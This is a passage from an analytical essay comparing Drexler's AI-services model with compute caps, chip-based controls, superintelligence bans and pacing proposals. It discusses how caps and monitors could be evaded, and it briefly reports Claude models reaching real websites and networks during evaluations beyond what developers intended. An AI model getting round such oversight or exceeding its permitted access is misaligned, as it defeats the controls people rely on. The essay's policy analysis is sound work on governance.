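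The speed figure rose ten-thousandfold, which is harder to reconcile with its original purpose. In 2024 he wanted the limit so that the most general parts of a system would not dramatically outpace the people supervising it. By his measure, 10²⁰ operations per second would run 25,000 copies of GPT-4 at human speed, which no team of supervisors could follow in detail. The 2025 cap might still work as a barrier to runaway superintelligence, but it would not keep people closely involved.

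### Chips, courts and permits

Aguirre thought governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the chips, a few firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. A top gaming card of the time would have needed about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so rules for large clusters would barely affect ordinary customers.

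Each AI chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and a monitoring station could locate the chip by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. Manufacturers could also make chips refuse connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. Or they could make a chip run only while it holds a licence for a set number of operations, so that officials could shut a model down by not renewing the licence.

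Aguirre would begin with an American request to stop training runs above the cap, then add registration and chip controls within about a year. A treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips would follow, along with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would see how much computing a company does without seeing its data or models. Even so, he admitted that at the national level this looks a lot like nationalising computation.

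He wanted strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Every company responsible for such a system would be liable, and the companies would have to divide the liability among themselves. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

One exemption, based only on size, would return a developer to ordinary liability if its model stayed below a computing threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. The developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the computation. The top tier of the graded safety rules prohibits anything above either cap until countries agree to raise that cap.

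### How a cap would favour modular AI

In arguing for the caps, Aguirre assumed that general systems need far more computation than narrow ones. GPT-4 took about 100,000 times as much computation to train as AlphaFold, which is superhuman at one task. A cap on computation therefore restricts general systems long before it restricts narrow ones. He expected companies under a cap to use perhaps half their allowance to train a general model and the other half to make it excel in a narrower field. The model would have superhuman skill in that field and nearly human intelligence everywhere else.

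Companies could then combine such models into the composite systems he recommends, in which only the whole system may be both very general and superhuman. People could read the messages between components and check why each component had been brought in. The cap is meant to stop companies from training one enormous model instead.

To enforce this, officials have to decide which calculations belong to a system. In the 2025 version, Aguirre counts every calculation that could have changed the output, going back through training, data preparation and the work of other AI models until he reaches a point where a person made a significant change. The total for an adapted model includes the computation used for the original. The total for a small model trained to imitate a large one includes the large model's computation, so companies could not declare only the small model's. Failed training attempts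 do not count if a person decided to discard them.

This is a sensible way to prevent evasion, but it fits poorly with the argument for modular AI. Suppose a company separately trains 20 specialised models with 10²⁶ operations each. Each model is well under the cap, but an answer that draws on all of them counts as using 2 × 10²⁷ operations and is illegal. If the company instead trains one general model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and adapts it into 20 specialists with another 10²⁵ each, the same answer counts as using only 7 × 10²⁶, because the shared training is counted once.

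The rule therefore rewards companies for making all the parts from one model. Drexler recommended nearly the opposite to guard against collusion, which was to use systems with different training and information.

### Narrow parts, broad knowledge

Like Aguirre, Drexler thought that very broad ability comes from coordinating narrower systems. In section 38 of the 2019 report, he compared AI to a company that runs a chemical plant and employs chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. These workers can train at the same time because each field needs little from the others, and merging their daily work would bring hardly any benefit. He thought the same would be true of machines, even without human limits on memory and communication.

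He also gave the example of a machine translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts were not assigned subjects but specialised during training, often in peculiar features of grammar and meaning. The method let researchers build networks with 137 billion parameters, increasing capacity more than a thousandfold with only minor losses in computational efficiency.

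The example supports specialisation, but not necessarily separate models. The experts learned together inside one system, and a regulator would see a single large network. Drexler complained that putting a complicated job into a black box hides how the work is organised, which is a reason other than efficiency to prefer visible divisions. But a company that cares only about efficiency could keep all its specialists inside one network.

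Section 39 is about how separate services could find one another. Neural networks commonly represent things as embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Drexler suggested giving tasks and services embeddings in the same space and sending each task to the nearest service. If the lists are scaled to a standard length, closeness can be measured by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

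Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the first number stands for chemistry and the second for translation, a request to translate a chemistry paper might be (0.6, 0.8). A program that predicts chemical properties, at (1, 0), scores 0.6. A general translator, at (0, 1), scores 0.8. A technical translator, at (0.8, 0.6), scores (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96, so the request goes to it. By 2018, search software could find the 100 nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds.

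If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower one that can train something new, and problems that need a new design could go on to research services. Limiting the size of each service might therefore make the collection slower or clumsier, but the collection could still cover any task.

Aguirre might dislike the mechanism, because an embedding is roughly the kind of compressed data he did not want AI systems to exchange. Engineers could log which service got each task, but they could not tell from the log why that service was chosen.

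The 2019 report gives even less support to limiting what each part knows. In section 21, Drexler accepted that developers could make some systems safer by restricting their knowledge. Systems for other tasks, such as the translator, would need broad knowledge, and developers could rely on focused training instead. He expected a component for chemistry textbooks to benefit from knowledge of mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to benefit from knowledge of chemistry and general history. Developers would divide knowledge loosely, based on what worked best, and not to restrict any part's abilities.

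Broad knowledge can also make a system safer. A system that has learned from news, fiction, law and history can better predict which plans people would find unacceptable. A cap low enough to prevent components from gaining this knowledge could weaken the predictors of approval that Drexler wanted to use to guide other systems.

### After language models

In 2019 Drexler described generality as a challenge for AI developers rather than a default. He expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. He underestimated how much one system would cover. Within a few years companies were selling single models that could translate, summarise, converse, answer medical questions and write code.

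In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler replied that general models make specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model with extra training in a field or with instructions, and the adapted versions tend to be cheaper, better at the job and more reliable. He also expected general applications to use several models, with the most versatile ones interpreting what people want and directing the rest.

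This answer is a good one for products, since a law firm and a hospital can buy quite different services that run on the same model. It is less convincing for safety, because the model still has broad abilities that new instructions can redirect. Drexler acknowledged that a language model could readily act out a dangerous agent.

Under the revised version of CAIS, a cap would also limit specialist systems more than it would have in the world Drexler described in 2019. A ban on giant models would have little effect on the makers of thousands of specialist systems that each need only modest training. But if those systems are adapted from a general model, limiting that model limits the quality of all of them. Under Aguirre's accounting of computing power, distillation does not avoid this problem. Someone who accepts the revised version of CAIS therefore has less reason to share Aguirre's hope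 that people would lose surprisingly little under a cap.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

A cap on computation limits ability less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Aguirre cited a faster rate for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year.

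The gains seem to be even faster for recent models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put model abilities and test difficulty on one numerical scale to compare models that had not taken the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap of *C* operations permits work that would originally have taken *C* × *gᵗ* operations. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, then after three years the cap permits work that would originally have taken 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, times as many operations.

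| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Gain after three years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 5 times | Nearly 9 years |
| Study cited by Aguirre, image recognition | 2.5 times | 16 times | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, general AI models | 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years |

At the fastest rate, a cap of 10²⁷ operations set in 2025 would by 2028 permit a model that would have needed more than 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2025. To keep the limit on ability the same, officials would have to lower the cap to about 5 × 10²⁴ by 2028, which is below the reporting threshold in Aguirre's plan.

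These calculations are rough. Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less computing power developers now need to match an older model, and the same reduction may not apply to models larger than any yet trained. Some improvements may also work only at a large scale, in which case companies limited by a cap would benefit less from them.

A model trained in December 2026 with just under 10²⁶ operations would use less than a tenth of the computation allowed by Aguirre's training cap, so it might meet the training requirement, one of two for the size exemption from strict liability.

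Applying the sixfold rate to the 21 months since Aguirre proposed the cap gives a factor of about 23. The model would then be roughly equivalent to one trained in March 2025, the month of his proposal, with 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than twice the cap. His accounting might bring the model's official total closer to the cap, since he would add the work of any AI that prepared the training data.

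### The case for a cap that leaks

Aguirre described the caps as starting values that the international agency could lower to compensate for better algorithms, or raise if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. He also admitted that if the rate for image recognition held for the most capable AI, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The caps would be a delaying measure, and the liability rules and safety tiers would still apply to models below them.

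A cap on training computation could slow growth in effective computation substantially, even if efficiency gains partly offset it. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. Aguirre reported that the computation in the largest training run had grown 100 million-fold in ten years, or about 6.3-fold a year. If that continued alongside a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, effective computation would grow about 54,000-fold in three years. Once companies had reached a fixed cap, only the efficiency gains would continue, and effective computation would grow 216-fold over the same period.

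The effect of a cap on training computation depends on whether companies would otherwise keep training with much more of it. If most of their progress came from better algorithms instead, a cap would restrict the less important source of progress.

Aguirre's training cap applies to each model, not to a company's whole research budget, so a company could run thousands of small experiments below the cap to find better algorithms.

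Lowering the cap each year is the obvious remedy, but enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. After five years at the sixfold rate, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³. By Aguirre's estimate of chip speeds, ten Nvidia H100s could perform that many operations in about five months. Inspectors who started with a handful of giant data centres would end up visiting university departments and small firms. Falling hardware prices would add to the problem. Aguirre cited a study in which the cost of the same performance fell by about 30 per cent a year.

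Models trained under an earlier, higher cap would also still exist, and Aguirre warned that it is exceedingly difficult to withdraw a system once people are using it. Officials would therefore have to lower the cap before better algorithms let companies train more capable models under it, which means predicting advances that nobody has made yet. Aguirre recognised that computation might become largely irrelevant and that governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. Those rules would need the definitions of autonomy and generality that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

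### Many permitted systems at once

Developers could get past a cap by using better algorithms or by combining systems that each comply with it. Aguirre conceded in 2024 that enough permitted systems, networked together, might already amount to superhuman general AI. A limit on training each network does not prevent this, because a company can still run as many copies as it has chips for.

The 2025 speed cap comes closer to an answer because it covers a whole system of connected networks and other software. But the cap, 10²⁰ operations per second, is so high that the system could still include those 25,000 copies of GPT-4, each working at human speed and sharing its results with the others.

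In section 40 of the 2019 report, Drexler tried to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. He started from narrow tasks that both machines and brains perform. A network that recognised images about as well as people needed 10¹⁰ operations per second to process ten images a second. If comparable work takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain, the task uses a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then correspond to 10¹³ operations per second.

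Speech recognition and translation gave broadly similar results, so Drexler concluded that a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second probably equals or exceeds the brain in computing power. In 2017 such a machine cost about $150,000. On that estimate, Aguirre's speed cap would allow the equivalent of at least 100,000 brains in one system.

The estimate depends heavily on judgement, especially about what share of the brain a task uses. Drexler noted that others had reached very different answers by estimating the computation needed to simulate a brain. Their figures ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10²² operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation was. At the top of that range, the speed cap would be too low to simulate even one brain. But a system can do a person's work without simulating a brain, so Drexler's comparison of tasks is more relevant to policy. His estimate also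 fits reasonably well with the computation GPT-4 needed to write at human speed.

Drexler expects AI development to produce a large network of capable services, and he sees that network as the source of AI's benefits. Aguirre has more reason than Drexler to want a lower speed cap, perhaps nearer to the 10¹⁶ of the September 2024 version. A lower cap would limit the networks covered by his concession, but it would also rule out most of the composite systems he recommends as the alternative to giant models.

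Officials would also have to decide when many copies of a model count as one system. Aguirre defines the speed of a system by the computation behind a series of outputs. Thousands of copies answering unrelated customers would therefore count separately, but they would count as one system if they worked together on one project. The meters on the chips would show the same total in both cases, so an inspector would need to find out what the copies were doing and whether they were sharing results.

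## Bans on superintelligence and on AI that improves AI

Under a cap on computing power, inspectors would still have to find out what thousands of permitted systems are doing together. Some campaigners would rather ban superintelligence itself, along with AI that does AI research, the process most likely to produce it. Their proposals conflict with Drexler's model more directly than a cap does. In his 2019 report, automated research makes a set of services general, and superintelligent-level services are the benefit people get from it.

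### What the campaigners would prohibit

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would not lift the prohibition before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They accept in the preamble that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so they are not asking for a halt to AI in general. The statement does not specify a duration, a limit on computing power or an agency to enforce the prohibition.

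*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a much fuller programme in three phases. Countries would immediately adopt the Phase 0 rules, which are meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions so that the rules withstand rogue developers and rivalry between governments. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, as a foundation for very powerful AI under human control.

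Phase 0 would prohibit superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment its developers put it in, and unbounded AI, whose abilities nobody can limit and predict in advance. Models above a certain size would need a licence. Regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that Karnofsky assessed in 2012 under its old name, the Singularity Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty article by article, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its technical decisions. The draft sets these limits on training:

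| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

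The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a thousandth of the training cap Aguirre proposed in 2025 and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expected better algorithms to make models of that size more capable.

Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

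People could still use existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT they already had. Companies could still make AI chips and sell them within the coalition, and researchers could still work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials could exempt self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits.

Researchers could not look for ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They could not develop methods for training a model across many small sites, or design more efficient AI chips. The coalition would monitor some research of these kinds and ban the rest outright. These restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence.

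In their draft, Scher and colleagues called restricting research "normally a bad idea" but gave a practical reason for it. They cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, after which 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what used to take 10²⁴ operations. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, this would happen sooner. Governments that limited computation but not research would eventually have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubted was possible and thought wrong in any case.

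### The research that Drexler wanted

These campaigners would stop much of what Drexler expected to make AI useful. In Section 1 of the report, he argues that machines can take over AI research one job at a time, from developing training algorithms to designing chips.

Drexler added that people who expected an intelligence explosion to wait for a self-improving agent had become complacent, because the process that could cause an explosion had already begun. Campaigners for a ban could fairly cite this warning, but his next claim, that research could speed up without obvious limits and remain "readily controlled", counts against a ban.

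Section 10 describes how automated research would be organised. Researchers discover general methods and components. Developers pick the ones that suit a task, add parts others have built, train the resulting system on data for the task, test it and revise it. AI can take over these steps in any order without changing the arrangement. People gradually move from doing the technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.

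In section 11, Drexler noted that in stories about runaway AI, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at understanding the world and seizing control of it. So developers will have software that is very good at building AI before anyone faces a dangerous agent. They will know how to handle this software because they will have trained and used weaker versions. They could seal it up and let it improve itself, but they could also use it for ordinary development jobs, where engineers can see and test each part.

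Someone who accepts this order of events can still draw the opposite conclusion, because if AI becomes skilled at building AI before it gains the skills that threaten people, that may be the last safe time to stop. Miotti and colleagues place one of their prohibitions at this point. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to begin before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. Drexler and the campaigners largely agree about which ability matters most, but disagree about whether people could supervise AI that has it.

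### Taking part, guiding and monitoring

Some feared that competition would drive humans out of AI research because people slow it down, and that safety would suffer. Drexler replied in section 24 that this confuses basic research with application development. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools, which researchers use to make better ones. Application development produces systems that act on the world, such as those that drive cars. Only basic research forms a self-accelerating loop, and its products need not affect anything outside the laboratory until somebody builds them into an application.

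He also distinguished three ways for people to be involved. They can participate by doing some of the work inside the loop, which may then have to wait for them. They can guide the loop by setting its objectives and assessing its results, for example by trying a new component in an application and reporting how well it performs. Or they can monitor it by watching where information and computing power go and what the finished components can do, and step in if they see something dangerous.

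Drexler argued that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the research loop without delaying it. Machines could perform every step of basic research while people decided its purpose and watched for trouble. He therefore concluded that the fastest possible progress in basic AI technology does not require giving up the human roles that matter for safety.

Monitoring of this kind does not require anyone to understand each network. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler suggested watching which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would have good reason to use services for cooking and delivery. If it began using services that synthesise nerve poisons and deliver them in food, an alarm could go off.

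The distinction shows that automated research can be supervised, but it is less helpful on whether supervisors can keep up. Monitoring is useful only if people have time to understand what they see and can act on it. Suppose a safety team takes 30 days to examine a new version of a research system. If a new version appears once a year, the team has 11 months to spare. If one appears every ten days, the laboratory has built three more before the team reports on the first. Either the laboratory waits, in which case monitoring does slow the loop, or the team is always examining a version that is no longer in use.

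Drexler's account contains a partial answer. New versions could accumulate inside the laboratory, and the safety team would need to examine only those the company wants to release. This works if the research systems don't affect the outside world in the meantime. But in 2026, Claude models reached real websites and networks during evaluations and internal use, where their developers had not meant them to do harm outside. The same general model can also do research for its maker and work for customers, so the line between basic research and applications no longer separates one set of systems from another.

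Section 24 does not specify what the monitors should look for or how they should intervene. Drexler expected later experience and safety research to settle that. In Section 23, he conceded that fast improvement will increase "the scope for bad choices and potentially severe risks". He hoped that better tools for design and testing would offset the temptation to hurry, which is reasonable but does not give regulators a rule they could enforce.

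### Would the bans cover a collection of services?

A country could have 5,000 AI services that each do a bounded job, none of them an agent with open-ended goals. Together they could outperform people at essentially every kind of mental work, including designing new services when somebody needs one. This is roughly what Drexler hoped for, but it is unclear whether a ban on superintelligence or on AI that improves AI would make it illegal.

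No single service would count as superintelligence under the Statement on Superintelligence, since none outperforms people at everything. The collection of 5,000 services does, and the signatories define superintelligence by what AI can do, without mentioning agents. Their concerns also suggest that they would want to include the collection. The preamble's list of dangers starts with people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, and 5,000 services could replace human workers as thoroughly as one machine could. But the signatories also praise AI tools, and a company could truthfully describe its product as 5,000 tools. A legislature that adopted the statement would have to choose between these readings.

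The conditions for lifting the prohibition might eventually permit the kind of AI Drexler proposes. Scientists might agree that a set of separately tested services is controllable long before they agree that a single self-modifying agent is. In that case his report could help to meet the first condition, but the prohibition would remain until scientists reached a consensus and the public supported lifting it.

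Miotti and colleagues would accept most of the 5,000 services, because they want AI to have predictable limits and a well-made service has them. But their ban on AI that improves AI would forbid the service that builds other services, and without that service the collection would not be comprehensive in Drexler's sense. A ban on superintelligence might also cover the collection, depending on how officials count systems.

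When ControlAI announced the plan, one reader argued that this second ban dealt with few dangers the other prohibitions missed, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. Miotti and colleagues replied that the ban applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people write by hand, so it left most harmless software alone. The reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI are trained by mathematical optimisation.

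The reader was right about what counts as a found system. The rule restricts only one use of such systems, improving other AI, but that use is common. The rule would allow a hand-written program that tries thousands of training settings but prohibit a neural network that does the same job better. Distillation would also count as one AI improving another. Developers also train networks to predict which answers people will approve of, then use the predictions to correct a chatbot. Drexler considered such predictors among the most promising safety measures, and a literal ban would prohibit this way of using them. A workable law would need exceptions, and companies could use each one to describe their research as permitted.

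Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and AI as a computational system, which could be made of many parts. Under these definitions, a sufficiently dangerous collection of services is illegal. However, the treaty's everyday rules apply to each training run. If a company trained all 5,000 services separately with 10²³ operations each, it would use 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, far above the ceiling, but every run would be within the limits as long as inspectors approved it. The treaty has no rule like Aguirre's method of counting, which would add together all the runs that contributed to an answer.

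Connecting the services might be legal too. The draft's definition of the methods that create frontier models leaves out techniques that don't change a trained model, such as writing better instructions for it. But the commentary would also restrict research into better ways of running models, which suggests that connecting services might not be allowed. In an emergency, the coalition's director could immediately change which research is forbidden for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to the change. Officials could then act against a collection of services they feared, if they noticed it in time.

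The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much better or cheaper, whether a person or a machine did it. Engineers could still add services for particular applications, which the draft encourages. People could therefore keep a wide range of AI services and slowly extend it, without the automated research that would raise the whole range above human ability.

None of these proposals exempts systems that are not agents, whereas Cohen and colleagues would ban only agents that plan far ahead. A company could follow all of Drexler's advice about bounded tasks, separate components and fixed software, and still violate one of these bans by automating its AI research or by building a system capable enough to count as superintelligence.

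### The campaigners' reply

A supporter of Drexler might object that such a ban restricts the safe design along with the dangerous one. The campaigners' main answer is that automated research would leave too little time to find out which design one has. Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and say this loop could also make limits on computing power ineffective.

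If automated research achieved ten years of progress in one year, at the threefold annual rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. What now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which 16 H100 chips could perform in 18 minutes. Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much, and progress might slow as the easy discoveries run out. Until that is known, a government that relied on counting chips would be taking a large risk.

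The campaigners can also cite the worry that a collection of services might begin to act as one system. Drexler took this seriously, and in section 10 he wanted safety researchers to look for "tightly coupled configurations" of research components, in which dangerous agent-like behaviour might arise unintentionally. In section 1 he also predicted that feedback loops would tighten as machines took over more of the research. If he was right about both, the most productive research system is also one of the most likely places for an agent to emerge by accident.

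He thought developers could manage this by noticing which arrangements behave strangely and avoiding them, perhaps with AI to help with the analysis. He considered this easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might be working against them. That comparison is probably fair, but it assumes that strange behaviour appears early and in mild forms, and people have less chance to learn from small surprises when research moves very fast.

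Another disagreement is about using powerful AI to make AI safe. Drexler expected superintelligent-level services to help people understand and solve the problem of controlling AGI. Scher and colleagues consider a similar plan, in which early AGI systems do alignment research so that a short pause is enough. They object that the early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The early systems might also have bad goals, and people would still have to get honest work out of them.

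These objections are stronger against a single general system than against Drexler's services. A program that searches for errors in a proof needs no goals beyond that task, and several different programs can check one another. The objections have more force when people cannot check the answer, such as whether a new training method will still produce obedient systems at a level of ability nobody has seen. Separate services would give more answers to that question, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

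The treaty proposal also questions whether defensive technology can replace a ban. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a while. AI might one day secure all critical software, for example, but before then there would probably be a period when it could break into software it had not yet repaired. With some weapons, such as engineered diseases, defence may never catch up. This matters for Drexler's plan to use AI services to prepare the world's defences, because faster research would bring forward the attacks as well as the defences.

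Campaigners admit some of the drawbacks of their proposals. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and create openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think a race to superintelligence would create more. Governments would interview researchers who used to work on forbidden subjects, track their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which makes these measures feasible. The measures would still intrude heavily on people who had broken no law, and would be unnecessary if Drexler is right that monitors can keep a fast research loop safe.

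### Slowing research down in 2026

By December 2026 this argument was about existing AI, which was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. Drexler broadly predicted this in 2019, although general language models are doing much of the work that he expected from specialised tools.

The change creates a difficulty for the draft treaty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AI was not obviously able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so governments could let people keep running it and concentrate on preventing new training. They wrote that checking whether someone is training a model is much easier than checking what an existing model is doing. A treaty that came into force now and covered only new training would leave models capable of AI research running in data centres all over the world. Officials would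 have to inspect what those models were doing, which Scher and colleagues had warned would be more invasive, and perhaps impossible if governments waited too long.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for something milder than a ban. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not call for a prohibition on agents or a limit on what AI can do. In Drexler's terms, the signatories want monitors who can slow the development loop as well as watch it. Drexler wanted guidelines that left the speed of development alone, so he gave no reason to build a way to slow it, but his design for AI services would allow one.

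Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

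The evaluators would do roughly what Drexler meant by monitoring. The power to block training applies to any dangerous model, while the waiting period targets automated research by interrupting the loop that Drexler thought people could leave running. The effect of the wait would grow as research got faster. If each generation of models takes a year to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If a generation takes a month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The safety team that needs 30 days to examine a new version would always have time to finish.

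The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what counts as a much stronger model. Ten successive improvements of 10 per cent each multiply to a factor of about 2.6, but a company might argue that none of them was large enough to trigger the wait. A research system built as Drexler recommended would be even harder to cover, because it improves a shared set of methods and tools and might improve greatly without ever producing one model much stronger than the last. To cover such a system, a waiting period would have to begin when the whole set had improved by a specified amount, which somebody would have to measure.

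## Would developers choose bounded services without a ban?

Drexler thought developers had no strong practical reason to build an AGI agent, and he headed section 12 of the 2019 report with the claim that such agents "offer no compelling value". Aguirre, in arguing for a cap, assumes that developers do have such a reason. The less developers want to build these agents, the less a ban would take away and the less it is needed.

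### The argument that services are enough

In section 12, Drexler applied his account of general ability to the question of demand:

1. Customers want tasks done, and no single task needs every ability.
2. A set of services that can develop new services can eventually do any task an AGI agent could do.
3. An AGI agent therefore offers customers nothing extra, and it is riskier and harder to build.

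The claim that services could do everything is close to true by definition. In section 13, Drexler wrote that anyone who expects an AGI agent to go beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as unworkable. But the definition doesn't settle what the services would cost, and Drexler listed time, cost and human effort among the things customers care about. If an AGI agent could handle a hospital's paperwork for half the price of a set of services, the hospital would have a compelling reason to use it. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether an AGI agent is harder to build than the services. Drexler inferred that it is from how much one system would have to contain.

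### Who chooses the strategy

Companies and governments might also want an AGI agent because people decide too slowly to keep up with rivals that have one. In section 27, Drexler replied by separating tactics from strategy. He accepted that competition will push people to let AI control missile defences and financial trades, where a short delay can mean a loss. But a strategy guides action over a long period, so its quality matters more than how quickly somebody chooses it. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest several excellent options, with the drawbacks and risks of each, and leave the choice to a person.

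People can choose a strategy slowly and still act fast. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows an immediate counterstrike. Leaders could approve plans that allow great flexibility in an emergency or, when time is short, pick by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler expected that events would rarely demand a completely new strategy at machine speed. He also expected senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out, since handing over each further decision would bring more risk and less benefit.

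This argument is persuasive as long as plans take much longer to carry out than to choose. Suppose a company spends 3 days choosing a plan and 87 days carrying it out. Letting AI choose instantly would save only 3 days in 90. If AI later cuts the 87 days to 3, the managers' choice takes up half the cycle, and a rival that leaves managers out can act twice as often. In his later essays, Drexler expected AI to speed up design and production enormously, which would make human choice a larger share of the cycle. The managers could decide faster, but they would have little control over the outcome if they spent only a minute picking from an AI's list.

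### Gwern Branwen's objection

The best-known argument against relying on tool AI predates the report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI that acts will be more intelligent than AI that only advises, and will outcompete it in the market.

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Human judgement may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Customers also rarely want advice for its own sake. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and many would rather not drive.

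The chess example is a problem for section 27, because picking from a list of excellent options is what Drexler wanted people to do. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. A government choosing between a cheap peace and an expensive advantage must decide what it wants, and a better planner cannot calculate that. People will probably keep choosing for longer when the options serve different purposes than when one option is better.

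Branwen put more weight on intelligence. A system can learn faster if it chooses what to learn from. For example, an engineer might want to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take about 1,000 attempts. If the engineer always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. Neural networks similarly benefit from choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

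Branwen also offered a short proof that an agent, given enough training data, should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always refrain from acting and only answer questions. Drexler could argue the reverse, that a full set of services can do whatever any agent does, because services include agents. Both proofs show only that a larger category contains a smaller one, and neither covers the drawbacks of having more options. Branwen acknowledged that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

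The objection is strong against AI that only gives advice, which is what Karnofsky had in mind and is close to what Bengio wants. It is weaker against CAIS because Drexler expected some of the services to be agents. Branwen's reading list omits this when it describes Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically. A program that picks its own tests, for example, is free to act only within an experiment that ends. Similarly, AlphaGo chose the moves it learned from, but its training rewarded only results within the game.

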